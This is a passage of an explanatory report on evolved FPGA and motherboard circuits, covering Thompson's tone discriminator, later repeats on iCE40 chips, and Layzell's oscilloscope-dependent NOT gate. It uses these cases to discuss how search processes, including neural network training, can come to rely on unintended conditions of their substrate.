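# Evolved circuits that depended on their hardware, and what they show about hidden dependencies in trained models

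## Background: how circuits are evolved and networks are trained

In evolvable hardware, researchers use a computer program to search for an electronic circuit instead of designing it themselves. The program makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, scores how each one behaves, and builds on those that score well. In the 1990s and 2000s, some researchers ran such searches directly on real chips, and some of the resulting circuits worked properly only on one chip, near one temperature, or close to a particular piece of laboratory equipment. Training a neural network is also an automatic search, which adjusts up to billions of numbers until the network scores well.

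How much reason do the circuits give to expect that trained networks also rely on conditions nobody intended? Some methods made evolved circuits portable, so that they kept working on another chip of the same type or under another permitted condition. Which of these methods would also help with networks?

In this report, the substrate of a design is whatever it runs on and whatever people test it with, including the chip, the power supply, the arithmetic, the data pipeline, and the measuring equipment.

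### Field-programmable gate arrays

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose user sets its logic cells and wiring by loading a string of bits. According to Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues in *From Configurable Circuits to Bio-Inspired Systems*, the string controls the function of each cell, the connections between cells, and the chip's inputs and outputs. The bits set switches inside the chip, making it a particular circuit. They are not a sequence of instructions like those an ordinary processor fetches from memory, decodes and carries out one after another.

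Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the Xilinx XC6216, the FPGA on which he evolved a circuit that tells two tones apart. The chip has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell exchanges signals with its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. A function unit at the centre of each cell performs one logic operation, which can be any function of two binary inputs, such as AND or OR, or a selector, in which one input determines which of two others passes through. Some configuration bits set the operation and which neighbours feed it. Others set the output on each of the cell's four sides, which is either the cell's own result or a signal that came in from another side.

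Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. He encoded everything he allowed to vary there in a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which gives 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits. All the connections inside the chip run one way, so no configuration can join two outputs together and damage it. A program can therefore safely load random strings, which a genetic algorithm usually starts with.

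### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled on breeding. It is the evolutionary method researchers use most often for circuits, according to Gordon and Bentley in *On Evolvable Hardware*. Each candidate design is a string of bits, which on an FPGA can be the configuration itself. Thompson kept a population of 50 strings.

The program loads each string onto the chip in turn, applies test signals and records the output. A fitness function then converts the measured behaviour into a score. The program ranks the 50 strings by score, copies the best one unchanged into the next generation, and draws parents for the other 49 places, with odds that give the top-ranked string twice as many expected offspring as the middle one. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands recommend ranks over raw scores in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* because the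 selection pressure then stays the same however far ahead the leader is.

The program then performs crossover with a probability of 0.7, cutting two parents at the same random point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. Finally, it mutates the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, which Thompson set so that 2.7 of the 1,800 bits changed on average. Without mutation, the population settles on its current best string and stays there, but too much mutation destroys good strings faster than selection can multiply them.

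This cycle judges a circuit by what it does, without regard to how it works. Gordon and Bentley recommend treating the circuit as a black box in this way. Any property of the substrate that raises a string's measured score therefore also raises its expected number of offspring, whether or not anyone meant the circuit to use that property.

### Logic gates and the digital abstraction

Engineers normally treat an FPGA's cells as logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are exactly 0 or 1. Physically, a gate is a small group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and it amplifies changes in its input. *Use of the CMOS Unbuffered Inverter in Oscillator Circuits* (Haque and Cox, 2004), a guide from the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains how to use an inverter (the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) as an ordinary linear amplifier. On a 5-volt supply, one inverter in the guide amplifies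 at inputs between 2 and 2.5 volts, where a small change in input produces a much larger change in output in the opposite direction. NASA's *Input Gate Circuit Converted for Use as Linear Amplifier* (1968) had already described a similar conversion for a gate with three transistors in series.

The digital abstraction is the set of design rules that lets engineers ignore all this and treat the transistors as exact gates. Some of the rules concern voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) gives an example in which thresholds are fitted to a real inverter curve. An output counts as 0 if it is at most 0.5 volts and as 1 if it is at least 3.5 volts. The input ranges are wider, with anything up to 1 volt counting as 0 and anything from 3 volts up counting as 1. The half-volt difference at each end is the noise margin, the amount of interference a signal can pick up along a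 wire and still arrive as the right bit.

These thresholds only work if the gate amplifies. As the input rises from 1 volt to 3 volts, the output has to fall from at least 3.5 volts to at most 0.5, a change of at least 3 volts for a change of 2, so the curve of output against input must be steeper than one to one somewhere. This steepness also removes errors, because each gate puts out a cleaner voltage than it needs to receive. In a chain of purely analog blocks, the small errors of every stage add up. The rules don't specify the output for inputs between 1 and 3 volts, a range the gate passes through every time it switches.

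Other rules therefore concern time, and feedback is the main difficulty. If a circuit has no feedback loops, an engineer can work out the value on each wire in order and add up the delays to find when the last one will settle. In a loop, a gate's output comes back and changes its own input, possibly before anything has settled. The result can then depend on exact delays and voltages. For example, two inverters in a ring have two stable states and a balance point between them, from which even a tiny disturbance tips the pair into one state or the other.

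Circuits with memory need loops, which designers control with a clock. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains, every loop in such a circuit passes through a register, a component that takes in a new value only when a shared clock ticks and holds it until the next tick. The designer makes the interval between ticks longer than the delay along the slowest path from one register to the next, plus a short allowance for the register itself. A further rule stops new values from arriving too early. Within those limits, the exact delays don't matter. For example, copies of the same Intel processor design have different delays, so Intel measures them and sells the faster ones for use at a higher clock frequency. The slower ones work just as well with a slower clock.

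One drawback of the rules, Gordon and Bentley point out, is that digital circuits tend to need more components than analog ones for the same job. But the rules let the manufacturer guarantee that the gates will behave like gates over a stated range of conditions, and a design that obeys the rules will work on any chip of that type. Human designers also have little choice. Thompson observes that a person designing without such limits would have to solve coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit at every stage of the work. Engineers instead divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and repeat the process at higher levels.

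A genetic algorithm does not have to solve those equations because it needs only the score, so Thompson provided no clock and placed no restriction on loops. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized that conventional methods stay within limited regions of the space of possible circuits, and that evolution can explore some of the space outside them, where better designs may exist. Some circuits outside those regions use parasitic effects, which are unintended electrical properties such as stray capacitance or coupling between parts that no wire connects. A designer leaves margins to keep these effects from influencing the output, but unconstrained evolution has no such margins unless the researcher builds them into the rules or the score.

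### Intrinsic and extrinsic evolution

Whether parasitic effects can affect a circuit's score depends on where the circuit is tested. Researchers score each candidate circuit on real hardware in intrinsic evolution and in simulation in extrinsic evolution. Both terms come from Hugo de Garis, an early researcher in the field. A test on real hardware includes all of the chip's physics, even whatever is peculiar to that chip on that day. A simulation includes only what its programmers modelled, and a detailed model of semiconductor physics can take too long to run for the thousands of trials that evolution requires.

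A circuit evolved in simulation can still depend on its substrate, which is then the simulator. Gordon and Bentley accordingly describe a circuit's behaviour in simulation as its behaviour in one operating environment. They give the example of the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, where researchers evolved logic circuits in a simulator because the intended chip would wear out after about ten thousand reprogrammings. The researchers allowed no feedback in the candidate circuits. With feedback, the search could have produced a circuit that relied on the simulator's timing, which real gates would not have reproduced.

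### How neural networks are trained

A neural network is a long formula. Its input, a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. In gradient training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further the network's outputs are from those answers. For each weight w, it then calculates how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Gradient training thus calculates a direction from the formula, whereas genetic algorithms find improvements by trying random changes. The loss measures the error on the training examples as the training hardware's arithmetic computes it. If the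 hardware departs slightly from the formula, the departure can alter the loss, but the standard gradient calculation has no term for it.

Reinforcement learning does not need a known answer for each example. The network chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a set of programming tasks, and the environment or a separate grader returns a number called the reward. The training program then makes actions more probable if a higher reward than usual followed them, and less probable if a lower one did. In the simplest version, the weights change in proportion to (r − b) times the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, where r is the reward and b is a baseline such as the recent average. The method uses only the returned number, so it does not need a formula for the environment. Training therefore depends on the reward that the environment or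 grader actually produces, including any produced by mistake. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to intrinsic evolution than gradient training on a fixed set of examples is.

### Hidden dependencies, exploitation and sensitivity

Genetic algorithms, gradient training and reinforcement learning all improve a score under the conditions that hold during the search, and a single notation covers them. Let d be a design, either a circuit configuration or a set of network weights. Let s be a condition, such as a particular chip, a room temperature, the source of the data or a version of the software. R(d, s) is the score of design d under condition s. A search that takes place entirely under one condition, s₀, looks for a design that makes R(d, s₀) as large as possible. The people who want the design intend to use it under a whole set of conditions, S. The size of the dependency is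 the gap between the two, and there are two ways to calculate it:

- average gap = R(d, s₀) − the average of R(d, s) over all s in S
- worst-case gap = R(d, s₀) − the lowest R(d, s) for any s in S

A circuit or network has a hidden dependency if it relies on a condition that held during the search or training but that nobody specified, and it performs worse when that condition changes. If a circuit's data sheet lists a 5-volt supply, the supply is a requirement rather than a hidden dependency. The gap also depends on which conditions belong in S. For circuits, an engineer can write these down as an operational envelope, a stated range of chips, temperatures, voltages and other conditions.

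The average form has a long history in optimisation research. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, survey methods for finding robust solutions, meaning those whose expected score stays high when conditions change after the search. They also report the objection that, in an average, gains under some conditions can cancel losses under others, so an erratic design can look robust. Suppose a circuit scores 1.0 on nine chips, including the one on which it evolved, and 0 on a tenth. Its average gap over the ten is only 0.1, but its worst-case gap is 1.0. Jin and Branke add that making a solution more robust usually lowers its peak score. A search that measures only R(d, s₀) gives no credit for the added robustness.

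A large gap does not show how the dependency arose. Exploitation means the search selected a design because it uses a property of the substrate. Sensitivity means the design's behaviour changes when the substrate changes, whether or not the property that changed helped the design get selected.

A commuter tries two routes to work for a month and keeps the faster one. Route A takes 25 minutes and route B takes 28, but route A is faster only because one of its traffic lights is stuck on green. When the city repairs the light, route A takes 32 minutes. This is exploitation, because the commuter would have chosen route B if the light had been working. In winter, snow adds ten minutes to both routes. Route A is sensitive to snow, but the dry roads during the trial did not affect the choice, because route A would also have been three minutes faster in snow.

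For both circuits and networks, if a design beats its rivals under s₀ but loses to one of them when a single property of the substrate is removed, that property decided the selection. A lower score on a second chip is evidence only of sensitivity. Showing exploitation also requires evidence about the search, such as the designs it rejected or the results of a second run without the property.

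## The circuit that told two tones apart, and later repeats of the experiment

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to look for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both tones were square waves, which switch between a low and a high voltage. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. Thompson chose the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, and suggested that such a circuit could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two frequencies.

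The circuit had to distinguish a wave that repeats every millisecond from one that repeats every tenth of a millisecond, using only the 100 cells in one corner of the XC6216. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a millisecond is at least 200,000 times as long as one cell's delay. A clock would have made the task easy, because the circuit could have counted the ticks in each cycle of the tone. A resistor and a capacitor attached to the chip would also have worked, since they charge at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done without them.

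### How a test became a score

Each test took about five seconds. The equipment reset the chip to clear anything left over from the previous candidate, loaded the new candidate's 1,800 bits, and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency. It shuffled the tones into a new order every time and left no gaps between them. An analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone, so a high reading meant a high average voltage. Thompson's fitness function combined the ten readings:

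fitness = 1/5 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

Here k₁ is 1/30,730.746 and k₂ is 1/30,527.973. Apart from these two constants, the formula measures the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The vertical bars remove the sign, so either tone can have the high output. Thompson allowed both because a search finds a solution more easily when there are more solutions to find.

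The constants correct a fault in the measurement. A circuit that passes its input through to its output is useless for this task and should score zero, because both tones are high half the time. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. If the constants are one divided by the readings from a pass-through circuit, as their form suggests, those readings differed by about 0.7%. Without the correction, this difference gave pass-through circuits a small positive score, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on them because no small change raised the score further. With the constants, a pass-through circuit scores 0, and a circuit that is always high for one tone and always low for the other scores about 2.

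The search exploited a property of the measuring equipment, outside the chip. The exploit was easy to notice because the winning circuits did nothing useful. A measurement error that favoured one working circuit over another would have been much harder to spot.

Thompson had also tried a simpler score, which recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 0 from a 1, but those runs failed. A search that works by small random changes needs a score that rises with each small improvement, and a score based on a yes-or-no reading rarely does.

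### Five thousand generations

The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input and, according to Thompson, scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, but its cells were already behaving as amplifiers. While the input was high, the output also made small oscillations around a voltage slightly below the normal level for a 1, faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1.

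By generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output for the 1 kHz tone was almost perfectly steady. A circuit that copies one of the tones can't score more than about 1, though, because a copied tone has a middling average voltage. By generation 1,400, this neat behaviour had gone, and the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms. The behaviour then gradually improved, but Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 would still seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer.

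By generation 2,800, the outputs had swapped to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining defect was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500, the oscilloscope showed the intended behaviour apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search to generation 5,000 without any visible change and took the best circuit from that generation as the final one. Its output switched cleanly when the input changed from one tone to the other, with no delay that he could see.

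Testing 50 candidates for five seconds each takes a little over four minutes per generation, or about two weeks for 5,000 generations. Thompson reports that the whole run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project. The search ran about 250,000 tests, so it tried only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations.

The 50 strings had become closely related before the scores began to rise, so nearly all the progress came through small changes to one family of circuits. This went against the conventional view that a genetic algorithm needs a varied population to make progress, and that a search is more or less over once the members look alike. The similarity between the circuits was useful later, when Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the chip.

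### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then worked out which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed. He first traced every path of wires and function units that led to the output and removed everything else from the diagram. He counted a cell's input as a possible influence even if the cell's logic function ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how these cells behave in unclocked loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

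A cell with a path to the output may still contribute nothing, so Thompson also tested the cells by clamping them, which means holding a cell's function output at a constant 0 or 1. Researchers who study neural networks use a similar method, called ablation. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and measured the score again. It removed the clamp if the score fell and otherwise left it in place, then moved on to another cell. The program built up the largest set of cells this way that Thompson could clamp at once without harming the circuit.

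The program tested each circuit for longer than the genetic algorithm had, to detect very small losses, but it still missed some. Clamping any one of several cells in the top-left corner made no measurable difference, but clamping them all had a noticeable effect. A test that removes one part at a time can therefore miss a group of parts that matter together. After adding a clamp to one of the top-left cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes, looking for occasional spikes.

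The working circuit had 32 cells. Thompson shaded a few of them grey in his diagram because they had no connected path to the output, but clamping them still made the circuit worse. Clamping the grey cells in the top-left corner did slight harm, adding unwanted pulses to the output or a small delay before it responded to a change of tone. Clamping the function unit of one grey cell at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, although none of the neighbouring cells used that unit's output. Two active connections also passed through this cell.

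The grey cells must have influenced the others by some route other than the normal wiring. Thompson suggested interaction through the power-supply lines or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, both parasitic effects. A designer working from the logic diagram would have removed the grey cells as unnecessary.

Thompson also suggested that the circuit may have had few working cells because of how it evolved. Genetic algorithms like his can drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm, and depending on fewer cells is one way for a design to be like this. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon for the same job, though he admitted that a genius could prove him wrong.

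### Changes of temperature and position

The chip's case was at about 31 °C during the run, give or take 5 degrees. To test the circuit on tones not used in the run, Thompson varied the input from 31.25 kHz down to 0.625 kHz and measured the average output. At 31.2 °C, the output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. In the band from 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, it flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The two tones used in the run, actually 10.416 kHz and 1.042 kHz, were well outside this band.

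He then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. Heating moved the band up until, at 43.0 °C, it reached the higher tone, and the output, which should have stayed at 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. Cooling moved the band down until, at 23.5 °C, it reached the lower tone, and the output, which should have stayed at 0, jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures it had been exposed to during evolution.

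A clocked digital circuit usually behaves the same at any temperature until it nears its limit, then fails abruptly. This circuit had no clock, so it could keep time only through the physical behaviour of its components, and their resistance, capacitance and delay all vary with temperature. Thompson did not think anyone could reasonably expect more of it. The equipment never tested a candidate at 43 °C, so none had ever lost points for failing at that temperature.

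Thompson next loaded the final population into a separate 10-by-10 region of the same chip, where the cells have the same design but slightly different delays and capacitances. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. He let the search continue in the new region, and it recovered perfect performance after only 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing. When he moved this population back to the original region, its best member also did worse, but another member worked perfectly.

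The best string was therefore sensitive to its exact position, but the loss was modest and the search could repair it quickly. The population already included related strings suited to slightly different silicon. This made Thompson optimistic, and he planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, under different conditions, hoping the result would work on any of them.

### How the circuit measured time

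Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell tried to find out how the circuit worked, and published their analysis in 1999. They had to look inside the circuit, or put it under abnormal conditions and see what changed. They could have learned little from its input and output during normal operation, because selection had already made that behaviour match the task.

They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit that the configuration would then describe. The diagram had three parts, labelled A, B and C, with several feedback loops and no clock. In many of its gates, one input could determine the output by itself. An AND gate with a 0 on one input, for example, outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of such gates blocked every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these parts settled at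 fixed values and stayed there until the input went low again.

Part C was built around a selector whose output fed back into one of its inputs after an even number of inversions and a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop can oscillate for a while but normally settles at a constant value. This loop produced the whole circuit's output.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit also responded to single pulses as well as to continuous tones, although the fitness function had never required this. After one short pulse, the output went high, and it stayed high after further short pulses. A single long pulse brought it back down. The time between pulses did not matter if it was at least 200 nanoseconds. In each case, the output reached its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

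The circuit was therefore measuring how long its input stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. (The online text of the analysis misprints these as milliseconds.) All the gates stopped changing almost as soon as a pulse began and stayed still until it ended, yet the output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways:

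- They monitored the chip's power consumption, which in this kind of chip depends on how fast the internal voltages change. It fell back to its resting level during each pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but for every feedback loop they managed to observe at least one signal while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. None showed any activity during a pulse.
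- Very short glitches might have circulated unseen, because the route to an outside pin could have smoothed them away. The researchers therefore designed a fast detector out of two cells on the chip itself, and it detected nothing in any of the loops.

They also simulated the circuit digitally, trying many different time delays and parasitic capacitances, but the simulated version never told the tones apart. The simulation did confirm that the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. They then built the circuit from separate selector chips, copying the way the FPGA constructs its gates and matching the relative delays, but this version did not work either. The logic diagram, even with realistic delays added, left out something the circuit needed. If Thompson had evolved his circuits in that simulator, the winning configuration would have scored badly.

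Thompson and Layzell found the next clue in the earliest circuit in the evolutionary run that had responded to the input frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had made changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell's logic function ignored.

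This comparison is better evidence that the circuits exploited the chip's physics than moving or heating the finished circuit, which shows only that it is sensitive to those changes. The two circuits had the same logic, but only one showed any trace of the target behaviour. The difference must therefore have come from the physics of the chip, and the later circuits inherited it.

Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, which let them explain most of its behavior. When a pulse ends, the gates in part A are free to change again and start to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C use the difference between these oscillations during roughly the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output high or low. The loop in part C then keeps the output steady while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell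 reproduced the roles of parts B and C in simulation.

The grey cells only fine-tune delays and are not the source of the circuit's ability to measure time. The delays on the connections from part A to parts B and C are critical, and every grey cell lies on or next to one of those connections. When Thompson and Layzell varied these delays in their simulation, the results resembled what happened when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip.

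That source remained unknown. Some physical state of the chip changes slowly during the pulse and determines how part A starts to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating glitches and other activity in the circuit, as well as slow warming of the chip by its own current. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate's output stays between 0 and 1 for a time. Their best guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high, but they could not confirm it.

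Thompson and Layzell concluded from their analysis that the circuit was very unlikely to start failing after long use, even though they could not say exactly how it kept time. The score could not show this, because each candidate had run for only five seconds at a time, and even a simple circuit with feedback can behave well for a long period and then suddenly change. In this circuit, a high input forces the same fixed logic state in every cycle, so errors have little chance to build up from one cycle to the next.

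### How popular accounts changed the story

Some popular accounts make the circuit more fragile than it was. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, it used 37 of its 100 logic gates, and five cells could not influence the output, yet the chip could no longer distinguish the tones when Thompson disabled any one of them. Thompson himself counted 32 cells. Clamping most of the grey cells caused stray pulses or a slight delay, and only clamping the one at the bottom right did severe damage. In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell write that clamping grey cells made the output less reliable, with occasional brief switches to the wrong value.

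Damn Interesting also says that the circuit did not work reliably on other FPGAs of the same type, which is close to what happened. Thompson and Layzell report that it performed worse on a second chip, but they give no figure and do not report that it stopped working. The 7% loss that people sometimes connect with this test comes from the earlier move to another region of the same chip.

The genetic algorithm scored circuits with the same formula from the first generation to the last, and it had no way to identify characteristics that might prove useful later. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a copy of an old magazine feature on swisswuff.ch, wrongly describes it as looking for such characteristics, beginning with any sign that an output was not completely random. The circuit with the constant 5-volt output won the first round because of noise.

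The idea that nobody knew how the circuit worked also persisted after the analysis. In the comments on Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007), a reader joked that since "the guy couldn't figure out how the chips did it", the only possible answer was God. Eight years earlier, Thompson and Layzell had explained everything except the slow physical change that starts the process.

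### Repeats on modern chips

Repeating the experiment became difficult soon afterwards, because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that these chips were unusual because the manufacturer published the meaning of every configuration bit. Later FPGAs had undocumented and often encrypted formats, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. This changed after Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out and documented the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap, low-power chip.

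Whitley and colleagues evolved circuits on a version of this chip with 96 usable logic blocks in its central column, close to Thompson's 100 cells. Unlike Thompson's cells, each block could receive signals from all eight neighbors instead of four, but could not pass a signal straight through to another block. Each block also contained eight logic elements, and the researchers switched off all but one. As in the original experiment, the circuits had no clock.

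Before evolving anything that depended on a particular chip, they measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which a signal travels through all the blocks in sequence, and loaded it onto four chips at 20 °C room temperature. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, so the fastest chip was almost 6% faster than the slowest. This spread is an example of sensitivity without exploitation, because no search had selected the oscillator for any of the four chips. It also gives an idea of how much variation a search could use.

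Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator, repeating an earlier experiment in which Thompson targeted a wave with a period of about a millisecond. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses counted, so a circuit that misses the target by 4 pulses scores 0.25 and one that misses by 1 scores 1. The best circuit's score rose slowly to a quarter of the maximum over 70 generations and reached the maximum about five generations later.

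The circuit performed less well than its score suggested. Its output was normally high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz above or below the target. A reading that is 100 pulses off earns only 0.01 under this formula, so the circuit may have earned its top score partly because its frequency happened to be close to the target during the one-second test. The researchers suspected that the test was too short to enforce a regular rhythm, or that the steep scoring formula caused the problem. They also wondered whether slow oscillations are harder to evolve on modern chips, which have smaller components.

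They then loaded the winning circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them, it produced no measurable output. On the third, it produced a stronger signal at about 30 kHz (± 5 kHz), about thirty times the frequency of a millisecond oscillator. This failure was much larger than the one Thompson and Layzell saw when they moved the tone discriminator to a second chip.

The difference may be partly due to the tasks. An oscillator has to hit one frequency, whereas the discriminator's two tones were a factor of ten apart, so it could tolerate a shift in the boundary between them. The length of the search may also matter, since Thompson's ran for 5,000 generations and this one for 100. Neither explains why two chips gave no output at all. Whitley and colleagues moved only their best circuit, and another circuit from the same population might have worked on the other chips, as happened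 when Thompson moved his whole population.

Temperature had a large effect too. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. After they refrigerated it to 7 °C, the correct output appeared only after several minutes, when the chip had warmed nearly to its usual operating temperature. These temperature changes were much larger than Thompson's, and the results come from a single evolved circuit, but they confirm that such dependencies are not peculiar to the XC6216, a chip designed in the 1990s.

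Whitley and colleagues were also trying to evolve a tone discriminator, which needs a much longer run. One obstacle was that each new configuration took about 3.5 seconds to load. Loading the 250,000 candidates in a run as long as Thompson's would take about ten days, not counting the time to play tones. The loading time in Thompson's setup had been negligible.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the tone experiment. The researchers mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40, and their system could load over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches. They evolved a working tone discriminator, which shows that unclocked solutions to this task are not limited to the one chip Thompson used.

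The software from the 2021 project is now public as *BitstreamEvolution*. Anyone with an iCE40 chip and an inexpensive microcontroller can use it to run similar searches. It can score circuits by the number of pulses they produce, by how much their output voltage varies, or by a combination of the two. Its recommended oscillator target is 1,000 Hz. Whitley also wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024).

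In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues applied the method to an image classification task. They started from reservoir computing, in which a fixed network with feedback transforms the input and a learning program adjusts only the weights on the network's outputs. They used evolution to change the logic functions inside the network as well, and in one version they took the answer directly from the output nodes, without weights. Evolving the functions improved accuracy by about 30%, and the circuits processed more than three million samples per second. Thompson had expected fast tasks like this to suit hardware evolution better than audio tones, because each candidate takes much less time to test.

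## Oscillators that depended on the laboratory around them

Thompson and Layzell could not find the source of the tone circuit's timing, partly because test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA's circuitry. The manufacturer also decides what an FPGA's basic components are. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) described a circuit board he had built to avoid both problems. Some of the circuits he evolved on it depended on things outside the board, including an oscilloscope and, apparently, radio waves from nearby computers.

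### The Evolvable Motherboard

The board is a triangular grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches, each able to join two wires. Up to six smaller boards plug into the grid, carrying the components the researcher wants the search to use, such as transistors, amplifiers or complete integrated circuits. The grid has just enough switches to connect these components in any combination, and Layzell put the number of possible circuits at about 10⁴²⁰. A PC can load a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

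A researcher can probe any wire of the grid, but not the inside of the switches, which are semiconductor devices packed 128 to a chip. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell expected that evolved circuits might use these properties, and planned to check by rebuilding the circuits with ordinary resistors in place of the switches.

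His first experiment already produced a circuit that used the switches' resistance. He gave a genetic algorithm a poor design for a single-transistor NOT gate, or inverter, and its score tripled over about 470 generations. The basic design hardly changed, but several switches now connected the transistor to the 0-volt line in parallel. This lowered the resistance of the connection, since two 50-ohm switches in parallel act like one of 25 ohms. The search had exploited a physical property of the hardware, though one that every switch on the board shares.

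### A NOT gate that needed the oscilloscope

Layzell next started from random circuits with two transistors. Each candidate received 100 test inputs, 50 high and 50 low, in random order. The score was the sum of the output voltages for the low inputs minus the sum for the high inputs, so a circuit with a constant output scored about zero. For about 2,000 generations, no circuit reliably beat that. Then one scored slightly above zero, and about 50 generations later the best circuit worked almost perfectly when Layzell watched its output on an oscilloscope.

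This circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line, so it should not have worked. Layzell found that the oscilloscope completed the circuit, because its input connects to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms. Engineers make this resistance very high so that attaching the instrument hardly disturbs a circuit. With a 2.8-volt supply, at most 0.28 millionths of an ampere could flow through it, but that was enough. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that a simulated version worked when a plain resistance replaced the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation.

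Without the oscilloscope, the gate would have had no advantage over a circuit with a constant output, so this is a case of exploitation. The gate scored almost the same when Layzell replaced its transistors. Moving a circuit to new components is the obvious test of portability, but it would have missed this dependency as long as the oscilloscope stayed attached. A later search, with ten transistors and a different circuit encoding, produced a NOT gate that did not need the oscilloscope.

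### A 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors

Layzell then tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave with no input signal. Designers usually set its frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, and slower oscillation requires a larger product of resistance and capacitance. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it, at some expense. Layzell wanted a precise 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors. He had reason to think this was possible because the tone circuit had apparently relied on stray capacitance for its timing.

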